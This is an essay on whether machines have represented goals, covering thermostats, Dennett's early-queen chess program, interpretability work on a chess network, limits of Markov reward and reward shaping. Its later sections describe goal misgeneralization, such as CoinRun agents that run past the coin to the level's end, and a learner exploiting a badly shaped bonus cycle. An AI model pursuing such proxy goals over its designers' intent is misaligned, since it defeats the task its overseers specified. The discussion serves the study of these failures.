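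The heart and the motoneuron fail the criterion because each has only one way of producing its effect. Ward also applies the criterion to Watt's governor and agrees with van Gelder's scepticism. The angle of the arms controls the valve, but only by moving a fixed series of mechanical parts, so the angle does not represent the valve's opening.

### Price's alternative

In an earlier account from 2001, Carolyn Price, from whom Ward takes the heart example, also thought that we should ascribe a represented goal only when it helps to explain behaviour. But she looked for variation in the *function* of a behaviour. A person may raise an arm to greet a friend or to shield her eyes from the sun. Raising an arm has no fixed function, so to explain why it was appropriate on a given occasion, we have to mention the goal the person represented. The blood's movement always has the same function, so we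 can explain it without a represented goal.

Ward objects that Price's account leaves out what happens inside the system. A bacterium whips its flagellum, a kind of tail, to escape danger at one time and to reach food at another. On Price's account, the bacterium would have to represent these goals, however simple its internal workings were.

Ward considers another reading of Price that avoids this objection. On this reading, different internal states must also cause the behaviour when it serves different functions. Honeybees that have found nectar perform a dance that directs other bees to it. Depending on the wind, the same flying movement might take a bee to different places, and a different dance would prompt it in each case. Ward agrees that the dances are representations, but on the grounds that a single dance can bring a bee to the right place through whatever movements the wind requires.

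The two accounts disagree about an animal whose navigational system always serves to bring it back to its birthplace to mate. Price argues that because this function never varies, the system has no goal that needs representing. Ward replies that if one state made the animal swim in water and fly in the air, always towards its birthplace, it would be useful to say that the state represented the birthplace as the destination. Ward also sees no reason why a state's status as a representation should depend on whether other states can cause the same behaviour. This seems right, because if Lucina could intend only to go home, that intention would still explain why she took the bus one day and walked another.

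### What counts as a different behaviour?

Ward's criterion requires different behaviours, but one can divide behaviour as finely as one likes. The heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. A motoneuron connects to its muscle at several points and might make it contract by releasing its chemical signal at different ones. If these count as different behaviours, the triggers qualify as representations after all.

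Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the purpose of the explanation determines which differences matter, and physiologists rarely care which connection a signal crossed. She acknowledges a drawback, which is that a state might then be a representation for one purpose and not for another. The second reply is that two behaviours are different only if the part of the system that receives the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this needs more detail and may be circular. Theories of perception face the same problem, since one can also count a bagel seen from a millimetre further away as a new stimulus, but the parallel does not solve it.

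Her criterion also seems to conflict with a common view about signals. Following David Lewis, several philosophers hold that a signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a description if the response varies with the situation. Ward requires the response to vary for the signal to be a representation at all. She answers that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. If a fixed response were enough to make something a representation, every heartbeat would be a command to the blood. The two views may also be compatible, because a command can have a fixed outcome, such as arriving at the nectar, while the movements that produce it vary.

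Finally, neuroscientists often speak of motor commands in cases that would fail Ward's test. She accepts this and argues that scientists use the word "represent" too freely. Someone who thinks a theory of representation should fit scientific practice will count this against her.

### The verdict on the set point

The outcome in Lucina's flat is a room at about 20°C. The set point contributes specifically to this outcome, because turning the dial up by one degree makes the room about one degree warmer. The electricity supply also contributes, but in the unspecific way that balance contributes to throwing a ball.

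Decouplability is harder to judge. With the dial at 20°C, the heating comes on when the room is at 18°C and goes off when it is at 21°C. If these are two behaviours, the same set point brings about the same outcome in two ways, and the set point is a representation. If the system is only doing more or less of one thing, like a heart that beats faster or slower, the set point is not a representation. Ward's second reply supports counting it as one, since the boiler responds differently to "on" and "off". But a critic could say that both responses belong to a single routine that never changes.

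A better-equipped system is a much clearer case. Suppose the same setting can make the system light the boiler, start an air conditioner, lower the blinds, or switch on electric heaters if the boiler fails. These are different behaviours by any ordinary standard, and together they explain why the flat stays at 20°C in both January and July. Anyone who accepts Ward's argument about the premotor state should accept that this set point represents a temperature to bring about.

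On Price's account, an aquarium heater that the factory has fixed at 25°C represents no goal, because it always serves the same function. Lucina's adjustable thermostat might represent one if warming the room to 17°C and warming it to 20°C count as different functions, as flights to different places do for the bees. On Ward's account, it makes no difference whether the temperature setting can be changed.

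This reopens the question of the governor, because Ward's verdict concerns the angle of the arms and the opening of the valve. Suppose instead that the outcome is a speed of 100 turns a minute and the state is the length of the rod, which a mechanic could change. The length makes a specific contribution to the speed through many different valve openings. If these openings count as different behaviours, the rod seems to represent a target speed. If they don't, the case for the simple thermostat looks weaker too. One could reply that the rod is a fixed part of the machine and not a state that prompts anything, but the same is nearly true of a thermostat dial that nobody has touched for ten years.

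So if one accepts Ward's criterion, the verdict is fairly firm for a controller that can use several quite different means. For a thermostat that only switches a heater on and off, the verdict depends on how behaviours are counted, which Ward leaves open.

Even the well-equipped controller supports neither the evaluative claim nor the self-ascription claim. The set point determines which temperature the system brings about, but nothing in the system marks that temperature as better than another. Many thermostats also have a screen that shows the target temperature to the user. If Lucina disconnects the screen, the heating works exactly as before, so the display is not the machine's statement of its own goal.

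## A chess program that brings its queen out early: tacit goals

Lucina's thermostat has a dial for the temperature it maintains. Other machines produce an outcome just as regularly but have no part that corresponds to that outcome. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known example in *A Cure for the Common Code?*, his review of a book by Jerry Fodor. A designer of chess programs had complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could usually chase the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The early queen moves emerged from other processes that the engineers had built.

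### Counting moves

Chess programs can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so they use an evaluation function, a rule that gives each position a number. Suppose a program plays White, looks one move ahead and scores each position as follows:

score = number of moves White could make next − number of moves Black could make

Chess players call this freedom to move mobility. Both sides begin by advancing the pawn in front of the king two squares. The table lists five of White's 29 possible second moves, each with the number of moves White would have next if Black passed.

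| White's second move | White's next moves | Black's moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | 13 |
| Queen to g4 | 39 | 29 | 10 |
| Queen's pawn to d4 | 38 | 30 | 8 |
| Bishop to c4 | 33 | 29 | 4 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −2 |

The program moves its queen to h5, which has the highest score of the 29 moves. A queen can travel any distance in eight directions, so an open square gives it many more moves. Strong players usually prefer the knight move, which scores badly here partly because the knight blocks the queen's path. After the queen move, Black can use a knight to defend the pawn that the queen attacks, then attack the queen with another pawn, and White loses time retreating.

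The scoring rule has no term for queens, the early part of the game, or checkmate, although checkmate is the point of playing. None of the positions in the table contains a checkmate, so the program needs some other way to compare them, and the rule lets it rank them before anyone can see who will win. The designer presumably chose mobility because players with more moves available tend to win.

Suppose someone changes the rules so that queens move only one square at a time. This program would leave its queen on its starting square and advance a pawn, while a program with an explicit instruction to bring out the queen would still bring it out. The designer's remark therefore predicts the program's moves well in ordinary games, but the scoring rule also predicts its moves when the rules change.

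### Four ways to get the queen out

Dennett's description leaves open what was happening inside the rival program. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, works through several possibilities.

1. A goal built during play: the code never mentions the queen, but one rule tells the program to create the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If these circumstances arise early, the running program creates the explicit goal "deploy the queen".
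2. The order of search: the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. The designer hopes this will keep the queen at home. But the scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so the program soon turns to the queen.
3. The opponent's play: the program uses poor tactics to fight for the centre of the board. Good opponents respond in ways that leave it no means of protecting its knights except the queen.
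4. An instruction: a line in the program says that if it is early in the game, the queen should come out.

Cummins sets the first case aside as boring because the representation does exist, though only while the program is running. The case still shows that reading the code is not enough. In the third case, he says, the goal is really the opponent's.

Even in the fourth case, Cummins denies that the program believes it should bring its queen out early. It carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The computer's system software may read the instruction, but the chess program does not. The program does represent the positions of the pieces. It can reason from this information and update it when the opponent moves, both of which he takes to be marks of belief.

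On this view, a program believes something only if it can use that content as a premise in its reasoning. A programmer who wants the program to have a belief must therefore do more than make it act accordingly.

### Fodor's requirement

*The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987), replies to Dennett. Fodor holds that to believe or want something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, and that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. He admits that the attitudes of everyday psychology don't always match inner representations. The chess program seems to have an attitude with no matching representation. When someone ties her shoes, her nervous system may contain representations, such as orders to particular fingers, that correspond to nothing she herself believes or wants.

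Fodor compares the situation with chemistry. Water is H2O, but the water in the Charles River is not pure H2O, and nobody thinks this refutes the chemists. Pure water is the core case, and river water is a derivative one. Fodor allows that some ascriptions of beliefs and desires are derivative too. In the core cases, a belief or desire is an episode in a mental process and helps to cause what follows. His motto for these cases is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

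The motto requires the material that rules operate on, such as the positions of the pieces, to be explicit. It does not require every rule to be explicit, and Fodor argues that some cannot be. A computer whose rules were all merely written down inside it would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with rules on it. Some rules have to be built into the way the machine works.

In the worked example, the program represents the position with its queen on h5, gives it a score of 13 and finds that no other score is higher. These steps cause the move. "Get the queen out early" is not a core case, because consulting that thought is not one of the steps. Fodor can therefore let the designer keep talking as he does, while denying that the program moved its queen *because* it thought queens should come out early.

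He applies the same distinction to the planets. Their movements fit Kepler's laws, but nobody supposes that the planets represent those laws. Behaviour that fits a rule does not show that the rule is represented, because the rule must also figure in the states that cause the behaviour.

### What Dennett has to explain

Dennett's broader view starts from how people predict things. Lucina could try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design. In practice, she would do better to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will act sensibly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He holds that any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires, however it works inside.

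The planets are not much of a problem for him, since treating them as rational agents adds nothing to the predictions of physics. The programmer is a harder case, because someone who can run the scoring rule can predict every move without attributing any thoughts about queens to the program. For her, the designer's remark seems to be only a convenient summary.

Dennett later answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of all the details. Early queen moves are such a pattern, and the programmer would miss something if she never noticed it. But this doesn't explain why the pattern counts as a goal. The program also regularly wastes time retreating its queen. That pattern is equally real and useful to an opponent, yet nobody would say that the program thinks it should waste time.

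*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) proposes that an organism tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about, and no inner state has the function of prompting the trait in the right circumstances. For example, some predatory fungi form a loop that strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against them. The fungus probably has no inner state that stands for a dead worm, but the loop's function is to kill worms. Planets have no tacit desires on this account, because their orbits have no function.

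Chandler applies the idea to the chess program, saying that it wants to get its queen out early. He takes early deployment to be a function of its behaviour, and cites Cummins's program that considers its lowest-rated pieces first. But Cummins describes early deployment as a side effect that the designer was trying to prevent. In the worked example, the scoring rule was meant to produce mobility and, through mobility, wins. Chandler's definition would support saying that the program tacitly desires to win, but not to get its queen out.

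### What Fodor has to explain

Fodor faces the opposite difficulty, because people resemble the chess program in many ways. Someone who learns that the match is off if it rains, and then sees rain, concludes that the match is off. She follows a rule of inference, but the rule need not be written anywhere in her head. Lucina's friends may say that she likes to be on time. If her punctuality is only a habit, Fodor must call this description derivative, although it may predict her behaviour as well as the statement that she wants a taxi. Much of what people say about each other's characters could also be derivative. For example, a man who "wants everyone to like him" may never have a thought with that content.

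Fodor can handle some cases easily. For example, a person may be said to believe a theorem she has never considered, because she would accept the proof if she saw it. Fodor treats this as a disposition to form a representation. But the chess program acts on its principle in game after game, rather than merely having the potential to do so.

The number of derivative cases doesn't worry him. He replies that common sense doesn't require every useful remark about what people want to pick out an inner cause, just as it doesn't require the water in the Charles to be chemically pure. This reply is fair as long as he has an independent way to tell which cases are core, and he accepts that he needs one. His criterion is whether the attitude is an episode in a mental process. That is clear enough for a program whose steps we can list, but nobody can yet list the steps for a person's vanity or punctuality.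 So we don't yet know whether the core cases make up most of everyday psychology or only a small part of it, and if they are few, his claim to have vindicated everyday psychology is worth much less.

Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues that our everyday practice of explaining what people do isn't a rudimentary scientific theory, so it contains no claims about inner physical causes for science to vindicate. Fodor's side can respond with a question that goes back to Donald Davidson. A person may have several reasons that would justify an action but act on only one of them. If that reason didn't help cause the action, what makes it the one she acted on?

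### When is information explicit?

So far, "explicit" has meant something like written in a diary. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, thought this comparison with written language misleads people. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four properties of words that Kirsh had in mind. A word has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning when someone moves it, has a determinate meaning, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Words on paper have all four properties, but representations in a brain or a machine may have some without the others.

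Information can be stored but take work to extract. Kirsh gives the example of the fifth root of 3125. This expression picks out the number 5, but less explicitly than the numeral "5" does, because most people would have to work it out. Likewise, a file of the program's last thousand games contains the fact that its queen usually comes out early, but a reader would have to replay the games and count to find it.

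A system can also use information immediately without having a symbol for it. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and each connection usually contributes to many things. A chess network may have learned that central squares are valuable, and this can affect every move it makes, even if no particular connection stands for the centre.

Kirsh concluded that explicitness depends more on how quickly a system can use information than on how the information is laid out. He counted information as fully explicit only if the system could access it in constant time, meaning the time needed does not grow with the amount of material. Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin went further and dropped the requirement of a distinct physical structure. In their view, information is explicit to the extent that a system can use it easily and in many ways.

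Steiner objects that this describes what a system can do with information, not how the information is present in it. A specialised part of the visual system may carry a content distinctly but make it available for only one purpose. The proposal also blurs the difference between information a system *could* use now and information it *is* using now, which matters if we want to know what caused a particular move. But Steiner thinks Fodor requires too much as well, because brains don't seem to contain symbols with fixed boundaries. His own definition requires a distinct structure whose function at the time is to carry the content. The structure may be spread out and share parts with others, as long as it doesn't coincide completely with the structure for another content. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also takes a middle position, keeping a requirement about structure but treating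 explicitness as a matter of degree.

The definitions give similar verdicts on the chess program. "Get the queen out early" has no distinct structure, so it fails Fodor's test and Steiner's. It also does badly on Clark and Clapin's test, because the program can use it only to choose moves and not, for instance, to predict its own next game. The definitions are more likely to disagree about a neural network, where a content may be easy to use but hard to locate.

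### Look-ahead in a chess network

Many modern chess programs evaluate positions with neural networks, so no line of code contains a preference about queens. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity instead, as Erik Jenner and colleagues did in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. They examined the network without the search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass.

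The researchers studied positions with one clearly best line of play, in which the network moves, the opponent replies and the network moves again. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced one square's values with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this changed the network's choice of first move. The square where its second move would land was often unusually important to that choice. They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Finally, they trained a simple decoder on the internal values, and it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in these positions.

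The decoder alone would show only that the information was present, but the replacement experiment shows that the network was using it. In a 2025 follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz reported signs that the same network processes moves up to seven ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

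These results give Fodor's side some support. Suppose a commentator says that the network gives up a knight because it is going to attack with the rook two moves later. The remark sounds like a typical use of the intentional stance, but it may also describe an inner state that researchers can read and change, and that helps cause the sacrifice. The results don't support everything Fodor believed, however, because the network's internal values form overlapping patterns, which fit Steiner's definition better than they fit the idea of sentences in a mental language.

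Even if the network represents a future move, it may not represent that move as a goal. It might predict the rook move, and this prediction might influence its first move, without the first move being made in order to bring the rook move about. It would help to know whether the same state leads to different first moves in different positions, as decouplability requires. These experiments also don't identify any state that represents winning. Training rewarded the network for good results, which may have shaped it to play winning moves without giving it such a representation.

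Dennett's example concerns a tendency that runs through many games, so look-ahead within a single position doesn't bear on it directly. Researchers could instead take a network that habitually brings its queen out early and look for an internal state they could suppress to end the habit without changing the rest of its play. If they found one, the designer's complaint would be true of that network in a sense Fodor could accept. If the habit disappeared only when they altered many unrelated parts of the network, no single state would correspond to the complaint, but it would still help opponents predict the network's play.

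## A reinforcement learner: a goal written as reward

The experiments on the chess network did not find a state that stands for winning. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually writes the goal as a rule that assigns numbers to what the agent does. The goal is then explicitly represented somewhere, though perhaps only on the designer's computer.

### Rewards, policies and values

Suppose Lucina buys a cleaning robot that switches between her kitchen and her hall every hour, regardless of what it does in either room. In each room it can sweep or mop. The rooms are the robot's states, and sweeping and mopping are its actions.

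A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Lucina's gives 3 for mopping the kitchen, 6 for sweeping the hall and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule that says which action the robot takes in each state, so there are four simple policies. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns from a given starting point. Later rewards usually count for less, and here each hour of delay halves them. If the robot starts in the kitchen and earns *k* on each visit there and *h* on each visit to the hall, then

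value = *k* + *h*/2 + *k*/4 + *h*/8 + … = 4/3 × (*k* + *h*/2)

| Kitchen | Hall | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mop | Sweep | 8 |
| Mop | Mop | 4 |
| Sweep | Sweep | 4 |
| Sweep | Mop | 0 |

A robot that learns to maximise value will therefore mop the kitchen and sweep the hall.

### What a reward means

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In their view, rewards are the syntax in which someone writes a goal, and the goal's meaning is a preference among policies.

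Suppose Lucina doubles every reward and then adds 3. The four values become 22, 14, 14 and 6, but the policies keep their order. On Abel and Ho's account, the two reward functions express the same goal, much as two different sentences can describe the same event. The form can still matter in practice. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but a dish to cook is an easier starting point for planning than all the restaurants to avoid.

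Meaning in this sense can be less specific than what someone has in mind. In a corridor where a coin always lies at the right-hand end, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end rank policies identically, even though wanting the coin is different from wanting to reach the end. The two rewards can rank policies differently only in corridors where the coin lies elsewhere. So the account is more plausible if the preference covers many possible situations, including some the agent never encounters.

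### A goal that no reward function expresses

Now suppose Lucina wants the robot to treat both floors alike and doesn't care whether it sweeps or mops them. Sweeping both rooms and mopping both rooms are then the two acceptable policies, so she needs a reward function that gives each of them a higher value than either policy that sweeps one room and mops the other.

There is no such function. Whatever rewards she chooses, a policy's value is the sum of the kitchen's contribution and the hall's. Let *K*ₛ and *K*ₘ be the kitchen's contribution when the robot sweeps or mops there, and let *H*ₛ and *H*ₘ be the same for the hall.

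- Acceptable policies together: (*K*ₛ + *H*ₛ) + (*K*ₘ + *H*ₘ)
- Mixed policies together: (*K*ₛ + *H*ₘ) + (*K*ₘ + *H*ₛ)

Both lines add up the same four numbers, so their totals are equal. But if each acceptable policy beat each mixed one, the first total would be larger. In the table above, each pair adds up to 8, and no other choice of rewards or discount would make the totals differ.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for the opposite case, where the agent must take a *different* action in each state. Its general theorem covers three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, there are tasks that no reward function can express in certain environments. Some environments have no such task. If there is only one state, for example, a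 designer can reward the acceptable actions.

Abel and colleagues also give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such tasks don't seem to be rare. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, under nearly all conditions reward could express only some of the sets, and it could express fewer when the policies within a set differed more from one another. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

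The theorem applies to *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. Lucina could get around it by giving the robot a memory. If its state includes what it did in the previous room, she can reward it for doing the same again.

Lucina could also use more than one reward number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward numbers can always characterise a set of simple policies like these. For instance, one number could be positive when the robot sweeps the kitchen and negative when it sweeps the hall, and a second could be the reverse. If the amounts for the hall are twice as large, to offset the discount, both totals are zero under the acceptable policies, and one total is negative under each mixed policy. Lucina can then accept only policies under which neither total is negative.

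Other ways of writing goals have different limits. Temporal logic can express conditions such as "eventually the robot reaches the dock". According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), temporal logic can express some rankings of policies that Markov reward can't. However, if the environment and policies involve no randomness, it can only sort policies into two classes, so it can't rank three policies as rewards can.

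### Five conditions

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a goal must be like for this to be true. The paper treats a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles on histories. Given some assumptions about how preferences between histories carry over to policies, a Markov reward function can express the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

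1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
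5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that one can give every whole history a utility. The fifth makes it possible to calculate this utility one step at a time:

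utility of a history = reward for its first step + discount × utility of the rest

Lucina's wish for matching floors fails the fifth condition, which allows an earlier experience to shrink a preference about what comes next but not to reverse it. She prefers that the robot sweep the hall if it has just swept the kitchen, but mop the hall if it has just mopped the kitchen.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis also excludes goals that involve incomparable values. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy, but isn't indifferent between them, violates completeness. A courier who must deliver quickly while keeping expected damage below a limit can violate independence. A fast plan that breaks the limit is worse than a slow, safe one, but if each is mixed with a very safe plan, both mixtures may fall within the limit, and the mixture with the fast plan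 is then better.

Risk aversion can violate the fifth condition. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will choose whichever number it didn't receive, so its total is always 1. Its best choice then depends on what it received, though giving it a memory would again solve the problem.

A goal that violates the conditions need not be irrational. Circular preferences are plausibly irrational, so it may be no loss if rewards can't express them, but there is nothing irrational about wanting two floors treated alike. Lucina can easily represent that goal in words. So an agent can represent a goal that no Markov reward function over its states expresses, and we should not assume that every inner goal is a hidden reward function of this kind.

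Bowling and colleagues also object to Abel and colleagues' approach of defining goals directly as preferences among policies. If the goal already specifies which policies are good, the agent has to do little more than carry one out. If the goal is instead a preference among histories, the agent must still work out how to bring the good ones about, which is much of what we expect intelligence to do.

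### Paying for progress

An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long effort. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she also tries to beat her time from the day before.

Suppose she gives herself a point for every minute she takes off her time and loses nothing when she gets slower. She could alternate between running her practice route in 60 minutes and in 55, and keep earning five points every second day without getting any faster over the long run. A learner that maximised these points could settle into such a cycle. If she also loses a point for every minute she adds, the cycle earns no net points.

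Andrew Ng and colleagues proved the general result in 1999. The designer gives each state *s* a number called its potential, Φ(*s*), which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The safe bonus for moving from one state to the next is

bonus = *γ* × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where *γ* is the discount, such as the one half that Lucina's robot applies each hour. Over two steps, the bonuses add up to

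[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀)

The middle state cancels out. Over a longer run, all the middle states cancel and the term for the latest state shrinks towards zero, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). Every policy that starts in the same state gets the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In Abel and Ho's terms, the designer has rewritten the goal without changing its meaning.

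A faster practice time serves the runner's goal only indirectly. A badly designed bonus makes faster practice times worth pursuing even when they no longer help her reach that goal.

### After training

Once Lucina's robot has learned to mop the kitchen and sweep the hall, she can switch off the learning and delete the reward function, and the robot will behave as before. Its policy doesn't contain the numbers 3 and 6, and nobody could recover them from it, because many other reward functions would have produced the same policy.

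If Lucina decides she would rather have the kitchen swept and changes the reward function, the robot will keep mopping until she retrains it. It resembles the stored-value agent from the lever experiments in this respect, whereas a learner that consulted the reward function when planning would switch to sweeping immediately. So we can't tell whether the trained agent contains a goal from the fact that the designer wrote one down, and we have to examine what training produced in the agent.

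### The coin and the wall

An early experiment showed that a trained agent's behavior can depart from its reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

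The learner had two parts. The "critic" estimated how much reward would follow from each situation, and the "actor" learned from those estimates and chose the moves. The critic gave much higher estimates near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

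The reward was for the coin, the critic assigned value to the wall, and the actor moved right. The critic's valuation had helped to train the actor but no longer guided it. Moving right may not be a goal at all, since a habit of heading right and jumping over obstacles might produce the same behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. On their definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if, in a new environment, it earns little reward and moves more like an agent maximising *some* reward than like a device following an arbitrary rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define how low the reward must be. Their definition also uses only the agent's movements, so it can support the behavioural claim but not the representational one.

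Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, which suggests that the standard agent got most of its coins in passing. The paper also describes an agent trained with a different method, called ACE, which showed it the new levels but gave it no reward information from them. This agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. A tendency to go right can't explain turning back, so this is better evidence that the coin guided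 the agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why ordinary training allows the problem. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of the training mazes, and no maze can yield a total reward above 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that stops within 0.01 of that average may well produce this mouse.

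Their alternative is to judge a policy by its regret in the maze where that regret is largest. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy. The corner-seeking mouse does badly by this measure because some mazes have the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy close to the best possible by this measure is also close to optimal in any mixture of the mazes considered. Current training methods based on regret don't always find such a policy, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues found them more robust than ordinary training. The designer must also be able to train the agent in the rare mazes and reward it correctly there.

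These methods make an agent more likely to pursue the cheese, but they don't show whether or how it represents the cheese. Other researchers have proposed accounts of what an inner goal would be.

### Models of how things should be

Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, of the same type as its model of how the world is. Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world but usually depends only on simple features. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep".

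For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a great cathedral should fit together. She can keep moving her design towards this ideal even if she can't say how far another cathedral falls short of it, or what odds she would accept between two inferior ones. Similarly, a rocket locked onto a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

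This works less well when the goal is far away. A schoolgirl who wants to run a large company can't steer straight towards it and must first choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices partly to maintain their identities, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". In the comments on the essay, one reader asks where these identities come from, and a reply traces them ultimately to what the brain rewarded in the past. On that view, past rewards shape a person's goals, but the goals are not about those rewards.

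Ngo admits that the idea is still rough and that he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. Another difficulty is that a detailed model of a cathedral could equally be a memory of one or a fear of one. It is a goal because the architect changes the building to fit the model, which is a difference in direction of fit. But the proposal does explain how two agents could rank every available policy in the same way and still have quite different pictures of what they are trying to achieve, a difference that a preference among policies leaves out.

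### How a goal divides experience

Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent's description of its situation separately from the reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that both come from the goal. Suppose you are walking to a park. If you only want to get there, all the routes are equivalent. If you also want coffee, you have reason to distinguish the routes that pass your favourite café from those that don't.

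Amir and colleagues take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things by the purposes they serve. To a thirsty person, very different objects can all be cups. They define a goal as a preference among probability distributions over experiences, and a "telic state" as a group of distributions that are equally good under that goal. When Lucina hails a taxi, her goal should make her notice which cars are taxis and whether they are free. If she were crossing the road, the pedestrian signal would matter more.

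This suggests a way to look for a goal without finding a single state that stands for it. If an agent wants coins, the difference between getting a coin and missing it should matter to it. The CoinRun critic's estimates were about the same with and without a visible coin, so they showed little sign of that division. But someone who wants to *avoid* the café would divide the routes the same way as someone who wants coffee. The division shows what the agent cares about but not which side it prefers, so Amir and colleagues also need the preference.

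### Wanting as predicting

According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and tries to reduce its errors, either by revising a prediction or by acting to make it come true. Some versions of the theory need no separate desires. If Lucina wants a drink, her desire is her brain's prediction that she is drinking, and she removes the error by picking up the glass and drinking. Andy Clark accordingly treats desires as a kind of prediction about what one would observe if one acted.

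The best-known objection is that a creature that wants only to avoid prediction errors should sit in a dark room, where it can predict everything. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, gives the usual reply that people have stubborn, optimistic predictions, such as that they will be well fed. Someone who stays in the dark room gets hungry and can correct the error only by leaving to eat.

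Colin Klein raises a harder objection in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Suppose Lucina acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to resist evidence, or a long spell of thirst would lead her to revise it instead of looking for a drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should stop acting on the prediction immediately. It could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless others. If her desires are separate from her beliefs, she can keep what she knows about water and stop wanting this water.

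According to Junker and colleagues, newer versions of predictive processing already make this separation. The agent scores each policy by how much uncertainty it would remove and how close it would bring the agent to its preferred outcomes. It stores these preferences separately from what it has learned about the world. An agent that prefers to see red may explore an entirely blue place, learn to expect blue, and still prefer red. The preferences function as desires, although some theorists call them "prior beliefs".

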